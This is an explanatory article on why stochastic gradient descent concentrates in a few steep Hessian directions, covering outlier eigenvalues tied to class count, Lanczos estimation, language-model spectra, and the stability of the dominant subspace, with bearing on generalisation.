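# Stochastic gradient descent in small subspaces of weight space, and what they explain about generalisation

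## What it means for training to stay in a small subspace

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training searches for weights that give the right outputs on a set of examples. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes all the weights slightly at each of many thousands of steps. A network may have millions of weights, so the search could move in millions of directions, but several kinds of measurement suggest that it uses only a few.

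The idea's best-known name comes from *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018), which found that a classifier's gradient soon comes to lie mostly in a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes. Part of the appeal is practical, since searching in fewer dimensions takes less computation. The larger hope is to explain generalisation, meaning a trained network's accuracy on data outside its training set. If training explores only a small part of what a huge network could do, that might be why the network learns something general when it could have memorised its examples. Whether this is right depends on what "small subspace" means, and researchers have used the phrase in at least four ways.

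### Steps, noise and curvature

Weight space has one axis for each weight, so a whole network is a single point θ in it. The loss L(θ) measures how badly that network does on the training data. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the examples. The gradient g is the vector of slopes of the loss along every axis, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. A step of gradient descent goes the other way:

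θ ← θ − ηg

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step.

Full-batch gradient descent computes g exactly by going through every training example before each step. SGD instead uses the average gradient over a small random sample, the mini-batch. This estimate equals g on average but differs from it at individual steps, and the difference is the mini-batch noise. The noise can be much larger in some directions than in others. The gradient covariance matrix describes how widely the gradients for individual examples scatter in each direction. It is the average of (gᵢ − g)(gᵢ − g)ᵀ over all the examples, where gᵢ is the gradient for example i alone.

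The gradient gives the slope of the loss at a point, and the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives how quickly that slope changes as the weights move. An eigenvector of H is a direction v for which Hv = λv, so a small move along v changes the gradient only along v, at a rate given by the eigenvalue λ. The eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, so they form a second set of axes for weight space, which we can rank from the most steeply curved to the flattest. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

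Three weights are enough to see how this works. Take three directions of length one, all at right angles:

a = (2, 2, 1)/3, b = (1, −2, 2)/3, c = (2, −1, −2)/3

Let p, q and r be the coordinates of the weights along a, b and c, and let the loss be L = ½(100p² + q²). The eigenvectors of the Hessian are then a, b and c, with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0. In the original weight coordinates, all nine entries of the Hessian are nonzero, so the flat direction, c, is not visible in the raw matrix.

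If training starts at the weights (6, −3, 3), then p = 3, q = 6 and r = 3. The gradient there is 100p·a + q·b = (202, 196, 104), and a step with η = 0.005 leads to (4.99, −3.98, 2.48). In the new coordinates, every step halves p, shrinks q by half a percent and leaves r unchanged. (With η above 0.02, which is 2 divided by the sharpness, p would grow at every step.) The weights end up at (2, −1, −2). All three have changed, yet the whole path lies in the plane r = 3. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2021) includes a picture of the same situation to show that a path can use few directions even when no single weight could be dropped.

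The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the part of the vector that lies in that subspace. If the subspace has perpendicular axes u₁, …, u_k of length one, the projection of v is (u₁·v)u₁ + … + (u_k·v)u_k. The length of the projection divided by the length of v is a number between 0 and 1. At the start of the example, the gradient has length 300.06 and its projection onto a has length 300, so the ratio is 0.9998.

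### Four claims under one name

Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how much of the gradient at a single step lies in a small subspace. In a classifier with k classes, the Hessian typically has about k eigenvalues far larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and the bulk subspace contains every direction orthogonal to it. The dominant fraction of a vector is the length of its projection onto the dominant subspace divided by its total length. For the gradient, this fraction comes close to 1 early in training.

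In the three-weight example with k = 1, the dominant subspace is the line along a. The dominant fraction starts at 0.9998 and falls to about 0.05 after ten full-batch steps, because p has almost vanished while q has hardly moved. If mini-batch noise then shifts p by 0.3 in either direction at every step, p is typically about 0.35 from zero. This gives the gradient a component of about 35 along a and less than 6 along b, so the dominant fraction returns to near 0.99. The path stays in its plane both with and without the noise. So for the same loss, whether the gradient lies in the steepest direction depends on the noise.

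Noise of this kind is realistic. In small ten-class image classifiers, Liao and Kyrillidis (2026, *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*) found that the top nine directions of the gradient covariance nearly coincide with the top nine of the Hessian. It also follows that a gradient may point almost entirely along a even when moving along a would barely reduce the loss. After ten steps, q alone accounts for about 16 units of loss, which no step along a can reduce. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) accordingly derives separate step-size conditions for updates in the dominant subspace and in the bulk.

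A different claim is that the whole training path stays near a low-dimensional plane, where "plane" can mean a space of any number of dimensions. The trajectory subspace is the plane that best fits the weights saved at intervals during a run, as found by principal component analysis. Li, Tan and colleagues used 15 dimensions for a network with 78,330 weights. A path whose gradients all lie in a few steep directions is guaranteed to stay near such a plane only if those directions stay fixed. In a network with three weights, for example, if the steepest direction rotated as the weights moved, each step could lie exactly along it and the steps together could still cover all three dimensions.

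Gur-Ari and colleagues give a solvable model in which the dominant subspace does not rotate. The model is a two-class problem where all the examples of a class are identical. The loss is curved along exactly two of the 2d weight directions, and these two stay the same throughout training. The gradient and the training path stay in the same plane. In real networks the dominant subspace does rotate, slowly in most of the cases studied. Liao and Kyrillidis found one network in which it did not settle, even though it looked nearly fixed when compared from one step to the next.

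The trajectory subspace is known only once a run is under way. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) instead chose a random subspace before training. They set θ = θ₀ + Pz, where θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with d columns, and training changes only the d numbers in z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network reaches a set share of normal performance, usually 90%. It was about 750 for one digit classifier with 199,210 weights.

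This works when good solutions are plentiful. In the three-weight example, every multiple of c has zero loss, so the solutions form a line, and almost any plane through the starting point crosses it. Ordinary training need not go near the crossing. The same paper has a larger example with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2 and so on. The solutions fill 990 dimensions, and a random ten-dimensional plane is enough to find one, although ordinary gradient descent moves in ten quite different directions. Including the steepest direction does not guarantee that a plane contains a solution either. In the three-weight example, the plane through the starting point along a and c contains the steepest direction and 99.98% of the length of the first gradient, but the loss there can never fall below 18, because q stays at 6.

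In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) studied how training affects a small change to the initial weights. They computed the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial ones for a network of 4,810 weights, and found about 3,000 directions in which training left a small change almost unaltered. These directions span the unchanged subspace. For a loss with a constant Hessian and very small steps, training for a time t multiplies a change along an eigenvector with curvature λ by e^(−λt), which is 1 when λ is zero. In the example, a change along a or b shrinks towards zero, while a change along c stays the same. Belrose and Scherlis call their subspace "the bulk", but it differs from the Hessian's bulk subspace. With k = 1, the Hessian's bulk in the example is the plane along b and c, which includes the direction of most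 later progress, b, while the unchanged subspace is only the line along c.

Training can also stay in a plane without leaving any direction unchanged. Suppose we add the term ½(r − 3)² to the loss. The run from (6, −3, 3) takes the same steps as before, because r equals 3 throughout and the new term has zero slope there. But a small change to the start along c now dies away like changes in the other directions, so no direction passes through training unchanged. Only one point of zero loss remains, and a plane chosen at random through the start will miss it. If we replace the new term with a constant slope along c, the weights drift out of the plane, but a small change to the start along c still survives. Belrose and Scherlis warn that different ways of measuring the dimensionality of training can give different answers.

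### The puzzle about generalisation

The classical theory of learning from examples considers the set of functions that a learner can choose from. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the theory's central result in terms of the set's capacity, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary data. If the capacity is finite, then with enough examples the error on the training data is, with high probability, close to the true error for every function in the set at once. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller, so a good fit is informative if the set is inflexible, but a set that can fit anything has no such guarantee.

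Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how poorly this describes modern networks. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and a convolutional network with 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 for each training image. After training on the correct labels, the network classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. The network again matched every training label, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give.

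Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the real ones. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made little difference to the network's test accuracy on real labels, which was 86.03% with it. The number of weights does not determine how well a network generalises, since a fully connected network with 1,735,178 weights also fitted the real training labels perfectly but got only 52.39% of the test images right.

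One natural reply distinguishes what a network could express from what training can reach. If SGD explores only a few directions, the reachable set might be small, and the classical guarantee might apply to that set. Li, Tan and colleagues say that reducing millions of weights to a few independent variables could explain good generalisation. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, had already argued for counting the directions that the data determine, not the weights. In a linear model with n examples and k weights, where k is larger than n, the data leave k − n directions undetermined, so they determine only n however large k becomes. For networks they use the effective dimensionality, the sum of λ/(λ + z) over the eigenvalues λ of the Hessian, in which a steep direction counts for nearly 1 and a flat one for nearly 0. The constant z sets how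 steep a direction must be to count. In the three-weight example, the effective dimensionality is 1.99 with z = 0.01 and 1.49 with z = 1. In a family of image classifiers that had already fitted their training data, the wider networks had lower effective dimensionality and did better on new images, which is the pattern that a solution to the puzzle would need.

The four kinds of subspace do not support this argument equally well. A ten-dimensional dominant subspace restricts a single step, but it can turn between steps, so it does not limit where a long run can end. The trajectory subspace comes from weights that already depend on the labels, so the choice of plane carries information that its dimension does not measure. A random plane fixed in advance does limit the reachable networks to those described by d adjustable numbers, but ordinary training does not stay in one. The unchanged subspace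 does arise in ordinary training, but its definition covers only small changes around one starting point.

Random labels are a more serious difficulty, because SGD can train a network to fit them. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if the set of networks SGD can reach were simple, training on random labels should fail and leave a high training error. The reachable set must therefore be large enough to contain a network that has memorised 50,000 arbitrary labels.

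Some researchers think the puzzle was always overstated. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces it with a polynomial of order 150 and a penalty that rises with the order of each term. The polynomial fits pure noise perfectly but still gives a sensible curve when the data have structure. On this view, a learner can have an enormous set of functions available as long as it favours the simple ones that fit, and older bounds cover this case because they depend on the function chosen, not on the size of the set. Sterkenburg and colleagues are less satisfied, because a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and the learning problem does not fix that language. If Wilson is right, a small subspace could still matter because training favours solutions in it, even though training can reach solutions outside it.

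Even then, the preference has to show up in the measurements. Wilson quotes a test that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, which says that a measure that gives the same value for natural and randomised data cannot be a good measure of generalisation. To pass this test, a count of used directions would have to be lower for real labels than for random ones, but Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the gradient concentrates in the steep directions with random labels too.

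## The few steep directions of the loss and where they come from

A network's Hessian has one eigenvalue per weight and, by definition, a few need not be much larger than the rest. Sagun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed the eigenvalues before and after training and found many at zero and a discrete set of large positive ones. The large eigenvalues depended on the data, and the mass near zero depended on the architecture. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, called the two groups the bulk and the outliers. An outlier is an eigenvalue that stands apart from the bulk on a histogram, and there is no fixed threshold for it.

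These early networks had only thousands of weights. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) reports that the pattern persists in full-size image classifiers.

### Finding the steep directions without storing the matrix

The CIFAR-10 network with 1,649,402 weights has a Hessian H with about 2.7 trillion entries, which would take up about 11 terabytes. But finding the largest eigenvalues requires only the product Hv for chosen vectors v, which a computer can calculate without forming H. Gur-Ari and colleagues compute the gradient g, then differentiate the single number g·v with respect to every weight, holding v fixed. The derivative with respect to weight j is the sum over i of (∂²L/∂θⱼ∂θᵢ)vᵢ, which is entry j of Hv. This takes as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. In the three-weight example, v = (1, 0, 0) gives (44.56, 44.22, 22.44),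 the first column of the Hessian.

Lanczos iteration then builds a small matrix that imitates the large one:

1. Choose a random vector and scale it to length one. Call it u₁.
2. Compute Huⱼ and record αⱼ = uⱼ·Huⱼ, the curvature along uⱼ.
3. Subtract from Huⱼ its projections onto u₁, …, uⱼ. Record the length βⱼ of what remains, and divide by it to get uⱼ₊₁. Return to step 2.
4. After m rounds, write the α values on the diagonal of an m × m matrix and the β values on either side of the diagonal. Find the eigenvalues of this matrix by ordinary means.

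These eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of H. Each eigenvector of the small matrix contains the coefficients for combining u₁, …, u_m into the corresponding direction in weight space.

Starting the three-weight example from u₁ = (1, 0, 0) gives α₁ = 44.56, β₁ = 49.59 and α₂ = 55.64. After two rounds the Ritz values are 99.998 and 0.197, while the true eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 0. The larger Ritz value is very close to the steepest curvature, and the estimated steepest direction, (0.667, 0.665, 0.337), is close to a = (0.667, 0.667, 0.333). The smaller one matches neither of the other eigenvalues. The method finds the steepest direction first because each multiplication by H stretches the part of a vector along a by 100 times as much as the part along b. The same holds for real networks. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) notes that Ritz values converge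 first at the edges of the spectrum, so a moderate number of rounds is enough to estimate the extreme eigenvalues even with 100 million weights.

Computing the bulk of the eigenvalues takes far more work. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular to each other, and spurious copies of eigenvalues appear. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 rounds on a language model and avoided this by keeping every vector and correcting each new one against all the earlier ones. The stored vectors took up about 750 gigabytes. They estimate that a run of this length can resolve eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest.

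### One steep direction for each class

Gur-Ari and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and found ten large eigenvalues. The number could reflect the ten digits in the images or the ten labels in the task, so they relabelled the images as odd or even and trained again. The images still formed ten clusters, but only two large eigenvalues remained. When they shuffled the original labels at random, ten large eigenvalues appeared again.

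Averaged over 200 realisations of the network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the density of eigenvalues dipped near the hundredth largest. These experiments left it unclear whether there are k or k − 1 outliers, where k is the number of classes. Liao and Kyrillidis found nine clear outliers in two of their three ten-class networks.

Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the steepest eigenvector of an MNIST network involved weights in every layer, not just the last, as one might guess because the last layer has one set of weights for each class. The eigenvector's largest entries were in the last layer, but they were only about four times as large as typical entries in the first hidden layer.

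A better explanation starts from how the weights affect the loss. They do so only through the network's k output scores. Write f_c for the score of class c. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_c = exp(f_c) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Differentiating the cross-entropy loss twice with the chain rule gives, for a single example,

H = JᵀAJ + Σ_c (p_c − y_c)∇²f_c

where J is the matrix whose k rows are the gradients of the scores, A = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The full Hessian is the average of this expression over the examples. The part built from output gradients, JᵀAJ, is the Gauss–Newton matrix. For cross-entropy it coincides with the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to the weights. The remainder comes from the curvature of the scores themselves. Near a perfect fit, A and p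 − y both shrink in proportion to the probability left on wrong classes, so fitting the data does not by itself make the remainder negligible.

The matrix A has rank at most k − 1, because raising all the scores equally changes no probability. Each example therefore contributes at most k − 1 curved directions to the Gauss–Newton matrix. Together, 60,000 digit images could still contribute 540,000 directions, so this limit alone does not explain why there are only about ten outliers. The examples must also curve the loss in largely the same directions.

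Papyan traces this overlap to class averages. The Fisher matrix is a weighted sum of ggᵀ, where each g is the gradient for one example with its true label replaced by another, such as a picture of a cat labelled "dog". The weight is the probability that the network gives to the substitute label. Papyan groups these gradients by true class and substitute label, and splits the matrix into four parts. The average over all the gradients produces the largest outlier, and the differences between class averages produce the next k − 1 (nine in a ten-class problem). The differences between substitute labels within a class produce a cluster of k(k − 1) smaller eigenvalues (ninety for ten classes), and the spread of individual examples around these averages produces the main bulk.

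To test the attribution, Papyan subtracts one part at a time from the matrix and recomputes the spectrum, and each subtraction removes the corresponding feature. This is stronger evidence than a matching count because it removes the suspected cause and leaves everything else in place. Another of Papyan's findings may explain why shuffled labels still give ten outliers. Within a layer, the gradient for an example is the product of the layer's inputs and an error signal passed back from the output, and Papyan finds that the class averages of the gradients are close to products of the class averages of the inputs and error signals. Shuffling the labels gives every class a similar mix of images, but the error signal still starts from p − y, so it still differs by label.

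If that is right, the number of outliers reflects how many labels the task has and carries little information about whether the network has learned anything general. The size of the outliers may be more informative. For multinomial logistic regression, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, Papyan proves that the ratio of outliers to bulk predicts misclassification.

Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, argues that these accounts leave the origin of the pattern unexplained. The large mass of eigenvalues near zero persists even when there are far more examples than weights, where the rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix gives no useful bound. Outliers also appear in a regression task with no classes, where their number grows with the number of inputs. Arjevani instead starts from a slightly altered, highly symmetric version of the problem. Symmetry forces the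 altered Hessian to have one eigenvalue repeated k − 1 times, and undoing the alteration splits it into k − 1 separate outliers. The detailed analysis covers three-layer networks on synthetic data, with only sketches for larger architectures, so evidence from ordinary image classifiers supports Papyan's attribution more directly. But Papyan's method takes the class averages as given, and Arjevani is right that it does not derive the pattern from the network and the data.

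### A model with two clusters

The two-class model of Gur-Ari and colleagues, whose steep directions never turn, is simple enough to solve by hand. The inputs are vectors of d numbers in two clusters, centred on μ₁ and μ₂, which have length one and lie at right angles. The classifier has a weight vector for each class, θ₁ and θ₂, so it has 2d weights, and its scores for an input x are θ₁·x and θ₂·x. Shrink each cluster to a point, so that every example equals its centre. The loss is then

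L = ½ log(1 + exp(−m₁)) + ½ log(1 + exp(−m₂))

with m₁ = (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and m₂ = (θ₂ − θ₁)·μ₂. These two numbers are the margins by which the correct class beats the wrong one.

Any change of weights that keeps both margins fixed also keeps the loss fixed. Adding the same vector to θ₁ and θ₂ does this, which accounts for d directions. Moving θ₁ and θ₂ in opposite ways along a vector perpendicular to both centres also does it, which accounts for d − 2 more. So 2d − 2 directions are exactly flat, or 1,998 out of 2,000 when d = 1,000. The other two directions are (μ₁, −μ₁) and (μ₂, −μ₂), where the first entry is the change in θ₁ and the second is the change in θ₂. The loss has no slope in any direction perpendicular to these two, so the gradient always lies in their span.

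Late in training, the loss is close to ½exp(−m₁) + ½exp(−m₂). With very small steps, m₁ grows at the rate η exp(−m₁), so after t steps it equals log(ηt + c₁) for some constant c₁. m₂ behaves the same way. The gradient for θ₁ approaches (μ₂ − μ₁)/(2ηt), and both nonzero eigenvalues approach 1/(ηt). When ηt reaches 100, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of about 99%, and the steepest curvature has fallen to about 0.01. The steep directions therefore flatten during training, while the weights keep growing slowly without limit.

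Real examples are scattered around their cluster's centre. Gur-Ari and colleagues ran simulations with d = 1,000 and random scatter of standard deviation σ = 0.02 in every direction, which puts a typical example about 0.6 from its centre. The scatter gives many of the previously flat directions small eigenvalues of order σ². The large eigenvalues remain, and the gradient still moves into the span of their eigenvectors as training proceeds. They found this numerically and did not derive it.

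With more than two classes, one steep direction per class can emerge during training. If the k centres are perpendicular, the loss depends on k(k − 1) margins, one for each pairing of a true class with a wrong one. Gur-Ari and colleagues state that k of these directions come to dominate, and a short calculation shows why. If every example gets probability 1 − ε for its true class and the wrong classes share ε equally, then for each class the matrix A has one eigenvalue of (1 − ε)εk/(k − 1), for raising the true score relative to all the wrong ones together, and k − 2 eigenvalues of ε/(k − 1), for raising one wrong score relative to another. The first eigenvalue is k(1 − ε) times each of the others. At the start of training all the probabilities are equal, so this ratio is 1 and no direction stands out. With ten classes and 90% probability on the correct one, ten directions are nine times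 as steep as the other eighty.

### Theorems for high-dimensional data

The two-cluster model applies only when the examples within each class are nearly identical. Several groups have since proved similar results for noisier data, in the limit of very many input dimensions. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) proved in *Dissecting Hessian* that the Hessian has low-rank structure in wide two-layer networks with random data and random initial weights. That result applies only before training starts.

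*Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2023) follows the Hessian and SGD together. Its simplest case is a one-layer softmax classifier trained on k Gaussian clusters, whose centres have length one and whose variance in each direction is 1/λ. In a simulation with d = 1,000 and λ = 10, a typical example lies about 10 from its centre, so the noise is much larger than the distance between centres, but it is spread over so many directions that it contributes only about 0.3 in any one of them.

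They split the Hessian into blocks, one for each class's weight vector. If λ is large enough and the number of examples used to compute the Hessian is a large enough multiple of d, each block has k outliers whose eigenvectors lie close to the span of the cluster centres. Each class's weight vector starts out unaligned with this span but lies in it, up to a small error that depends on λ, after a number of steps proportional to 1/η. This result is about the weights, whereas Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the gradient. Their training rule also includes a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The two-cluster model has no such penalty, so any part of the random starting weights that lies in the flat directions remains there throughout training.

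For a network with a hidden layer, they studied four clusters with two labels. The clusters at μ and −μ have one label and those at ν and −ν have the other, so no flat boundary can separate the labels. When the hidden layer is wide, the second layer's block of the Hessian starts with a single outlier, and during training four outliers separate from its bulk, one for each cluster. There is therefore not always one outlier per class. In the odd/even experiment, ten clusters of digits with two labels gave only two large eigenvalues. Both results can hold because the theorem counts every outlier in one layer's block, while Gur-Ari and colleagues counted the large eigenvalues of the whole matrix.

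SGD sometimes fails on the four-cluster problem and settles on a classifier that recognises only some of the clusters. The number of outliers then matches the number of clusters it recognises, and the weights align just as well with the smaller subspace. Alignment therefore doesn't show that training has succeeded. Ben Arous and colleagues suggest that the number of outliers might show this when the number of clusters is known. The chance of failure falls exponentially as the hidden layer gets wider. All these proofs rely on the noise being Gaussian and equally strong in every direction.

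*Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) extends part of the result beyond the path of SGD. With perpendicular centres and a large enough λ, the Hessian has at least one outlier at every point of weight space, for any fixed ratio of examples to dimensions. So the data and the loss can produce an outlier without any training.

The outliers so far have been positive, so the loss rises steeply on both sides. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a role for negative ones. They study inputs that are pure Gaussian noise, with labels that depend only on a few hidden directions in the input. A two-layer network learns some of these directions within a fixed number of gradient steps, but others are hard. For example, if the label is the square of the input's component along a hidden direction, the sign of that component is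 lost, and the early gradients carry almost no information about where the direction lies. Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of steps, the network's weights are still nearly perpendicular to the hard directions.

When the ratio of examples to input dimensions exceeds a threshold, the Hessian at that stage develops negative outlier eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors line up with the hard directions, so the loss curves downwards there and gradient descent can escape. For a single neuron learning the squared component, Montanari and Wang predict a threshold of about 6 examples per dimension, which matches their simulations. A specially designed algorithm needs only 0.5. In a run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the test loss hardly moved. Only later did the neuron turn to the hidden direction and the gap between the two losses close, a delayed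 improvement on new data known as grokking. Montanari and Wang proved the threshold for the Hessian, but the claim that it governs the later course of training rests on a heuristic argument and the simulations.

Because only the directions with the largest eigenvalues count as dominant, a direction with strong negative curvature falls in the bulk subspace. In Montanari and Wang's model, however, such a direction carries what the network still has to learn.

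### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, so every token in its vocabulary is a class. If the pattern from image classifiers also held for language models, the dominant subspace would have thousands or tens of thousands of dimensions.

Meterez and colleagues looked for this in a model with 150 million weights outside its embedding layers, trained on 3 billion tokens. They used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, because the usual 50,257 would have put 40% of such a small model's weights into the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. With batches of 1 and 64 sequences, the spectrum split at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The eigenvectors above the split lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score for each token. In the MNIST network, by contrast, the steepest direction involved every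 layer.

Below the split, the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix fell roughly as i^(−0.96), where i is the eigenvalue's rank. The two-millionth eigenvalue is therefore about half the size of the millionth, and the tail has no clear point where curvature stops mattering. The full Hessian's eigenvalues fell more slowly, roughly as i^(−0.65). Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, mention a 2025 study by Tang and colleagues that also found power laws, in convolutional networks and language models.

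The match with the vocabulary size is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker than for the match with the number of classes in image networks. A run of 1,200 Lanczos rounds cannot resolve 8,192 separate eigenvalues, so each Ritz value represents a group of them and the position of the split is an estimate. Meterez and colleagues also tested only one vocabulary size, so they have no equivalent of the odd/even experiment.

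With batches of 1,024 sequences, the group of steep directions in the unembedding layer disappeared. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to their optimiser, Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. They argue that this rescaling cancels the token-related curvature when batches are large, but only part of it when they are small. After rescaling, the most extreme outliers at this batch size were in a different type of layer, and some were negative. They suggest that these outliers come from neurons that almost never activate, a cause unrelated to classes.

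Granziol and Juarev measured much larger models, up to an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. They estimated Hv by computing the gradient at θ + εv and θ − εv and dividing the difference by 2ε, which avoids differentiating twice. The estimated spectrum depends heavily on ε. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, isolated outliers appeared for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 and 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. For the largest model they ran only ten Lanczos rounds. The result included very large negative eigenvalues, but ten Ritz values are too few to show whether there is a steep direction for each token.

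They also tested whether the Hessian of a language model splits into blocks, one for each layer, as many practical methods assume. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, ignoring the connections between blocks gave an average relative error of 94% in the Hessian-vector product Hv. Theorems about the Hessian of a single layer, including those of Ben Arous and colleagues for two-layer networks, may therefore miss much of the curvature in a language model.

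## Whether the steep subspace stays the same during training

The Hessian changes as the weights move, so the steep directions can confine a long run to a small plane only if they turn little along the way. To check this, Gur-Ari and colleagues compared the dominant subspace at an earlier and a later step. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the earlier subspace, and let v₁′, …, v_k′ be the top k eigenvectors at the later step. The subspace overlap is

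(1/k) Σᵢ ‖Pvᵢ′‖²

Each term is the share of a later eigenvector's squared length that lies in the earlier subspace, so the overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. If every direction in the later subspace is tilted 10 degrees out of the earlier one, the overlap is 0.97. At 45 degrees it is 0.5. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces in a network with 90,000 weights have an overlap of about 0.0001, so even a moderate value is far above chance.

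The overlap does not change when the eigenvectors rotate within the subspace. In the three-weight example with k = 2, the steepest directions are a and b. If the later eigenvectors were (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, each would be 45 degrees from both a and b, but they would span the same plane, so the overlap would still be 1. In real networks, Gur-Ari and colleagues saw individual eigenvectors rotate quickly at some times and stay almost fixed at others, while their span persisted.

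Their 2018 measurements covered a fully connected network on MNIST, and both a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image classifier) on CIFAR-10. They computed each Hessian over the whole training set, so mini-batch noise did not affect the comparison. After about 100 steps, the top ten directions kept a high overlap with the top ten at much later steps. The next ten lost their overlap quickly, however late the comparison began. When they varied the number of directions in the fully connected network and ResNet-18, the average overlap stayed about the same up to nine directions and fell steadily from ten onwards. This drop is clearer evidence than the eigenvalues that there are k − 1 stable directions rather than k.

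The gap between the outliers and the bulk can explain the difference between the top ten and the next ten. If two perpendicular directions have curvatures 100 and 1, and training adds a cross term of 1 between them to the Hessian, the steeper eigenvector turns by about 0.6 degrees. If the curvatures are 1.1 and 1, the same change turns it by about 44 degrees. In general, the Davis–Kahan theorem limits a subspace's rotation to roughly the change in the matrix divided by the gap between the subspace's eigenvalues and the rest. Bulk eigenvalues lie close together, so a small change in the Hessian can mix their eigenvectors. Outliers of similar size can mix with each other for the same reason, but they don't mix easily with the bulk.

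### Separating slow rotation from small steps

A high overlap might mean only that the weights have hardly moved. Liao and Kyrillidis make this objection precise. If the Hessian changes at a bounded rate as the weights move from θ to θ′, the Davis–Kahan theorem gives

overlap ≥ 1 − c‖θ − θ′‖²

where c depends on the gap and on the loss's third derivatives. The distance between consecutive checkpoints is proportional to the learning rate, so a small enough learning rate pushes the overlap as close to 1 as one likes. Liao and Kyrillidis therefore divide the change in the subspace by the distance that the weights have moved:

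instability = √(1 − overlap) / ‖θ − θ′‖

For a single direction, the numerator of the instability is the sine of the angle the direction has turned. Suppose the steepest direction turns by one radian for every unit of distance the weights travel. Checkpoints 0.1 apart have an overlap of 0.990, and checkpoints 0.01 apart have an overlap of 0.9999, which looks almost perfect. The instability is about 1 in both cases, and after about 1.6 units of travel the steepest direction is perpendicular to its original direction.

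The instability can also be misleading. Its numerator never exceeds 1, so the instability is small whenever the weights move very far, even if the subspace has changed completely. Liao and Kyrillidis call a subspace stable only if its overlap is close to 1 and its instability is low.

They describe the 2018 study as a comparison of consecutive checkpoints, but Gur-Ari and colleagues also compared subspaces many steps apart, where the small size of each step is less of a concern. Even so, the weights may move very little over many steps late in training.

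Liao and Kyrillidis trained three small ten-class classifiers with plain SGD, repeating each run four times. One was a fully connected network with about 235,000 weights, trained on 10,000 MNIST images. The other two were convolutional networks with two and three convolutional layers, each trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The three-layer network also had batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a standard mean and spread within the mini-batch. At checkpoints 100 or 300 steps apart, they compared the top 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20 directions of the Hessian.

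In the fully connected and two-layer convolutional networks, every choice of dimension gave an almost perfect overlap, except five dimensions in the convolutional network. But only the nine-dimensional subspace also had consistently low instability. Liao and Kyrillidis suggest that a smaller subspace includes only part of a group of directions that rotate among themselves, while a larger one includes unstable directions from the bulk. This result matches the drop after k − 1 dimensions reported in 2018 and shows that the drop does not depend on small steps.

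The three-layer network failed the test. The overlap between its checkpoints stayed close to 1, but the instability showed that even the nine-dimensional subspace had not settled. The cause is unclear because this network differs from the two-layer one in both depth and batch normalisation. ResNet-18 also has batch normalisation, but its top directions persisted in the 2018 measurements. The value of the instability also depends on the scale of the weights, which batch normalisation makes partly arbitrary. Doubling all the weights that feed a normalised feature leaves the output unchanged, but the weights must then move twice as far to make the same rotation. The eigenvalues still suggest that the subspace had not settled, because without a clear gap between outliers and bulk, little kept the steep directions from mixing with the others.

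### Why the subspace turns slowly when there is a gap

Liao and Kyrillidis explain the stable cases by describing the steep subspace in terms of class gradients. Let g_c be the average gradient over the examples of class c, and g the average over all examples. The gradient covariance is the scatter of the class averages around g plus the scatter of individual examples around their class averages. The first term involves only the k vectors g_c − g, one per class. Weighted by class size, these vectors add up to zero, so they span at most k − 1 dimensions, which would explain why nine directions are stable and not ten.

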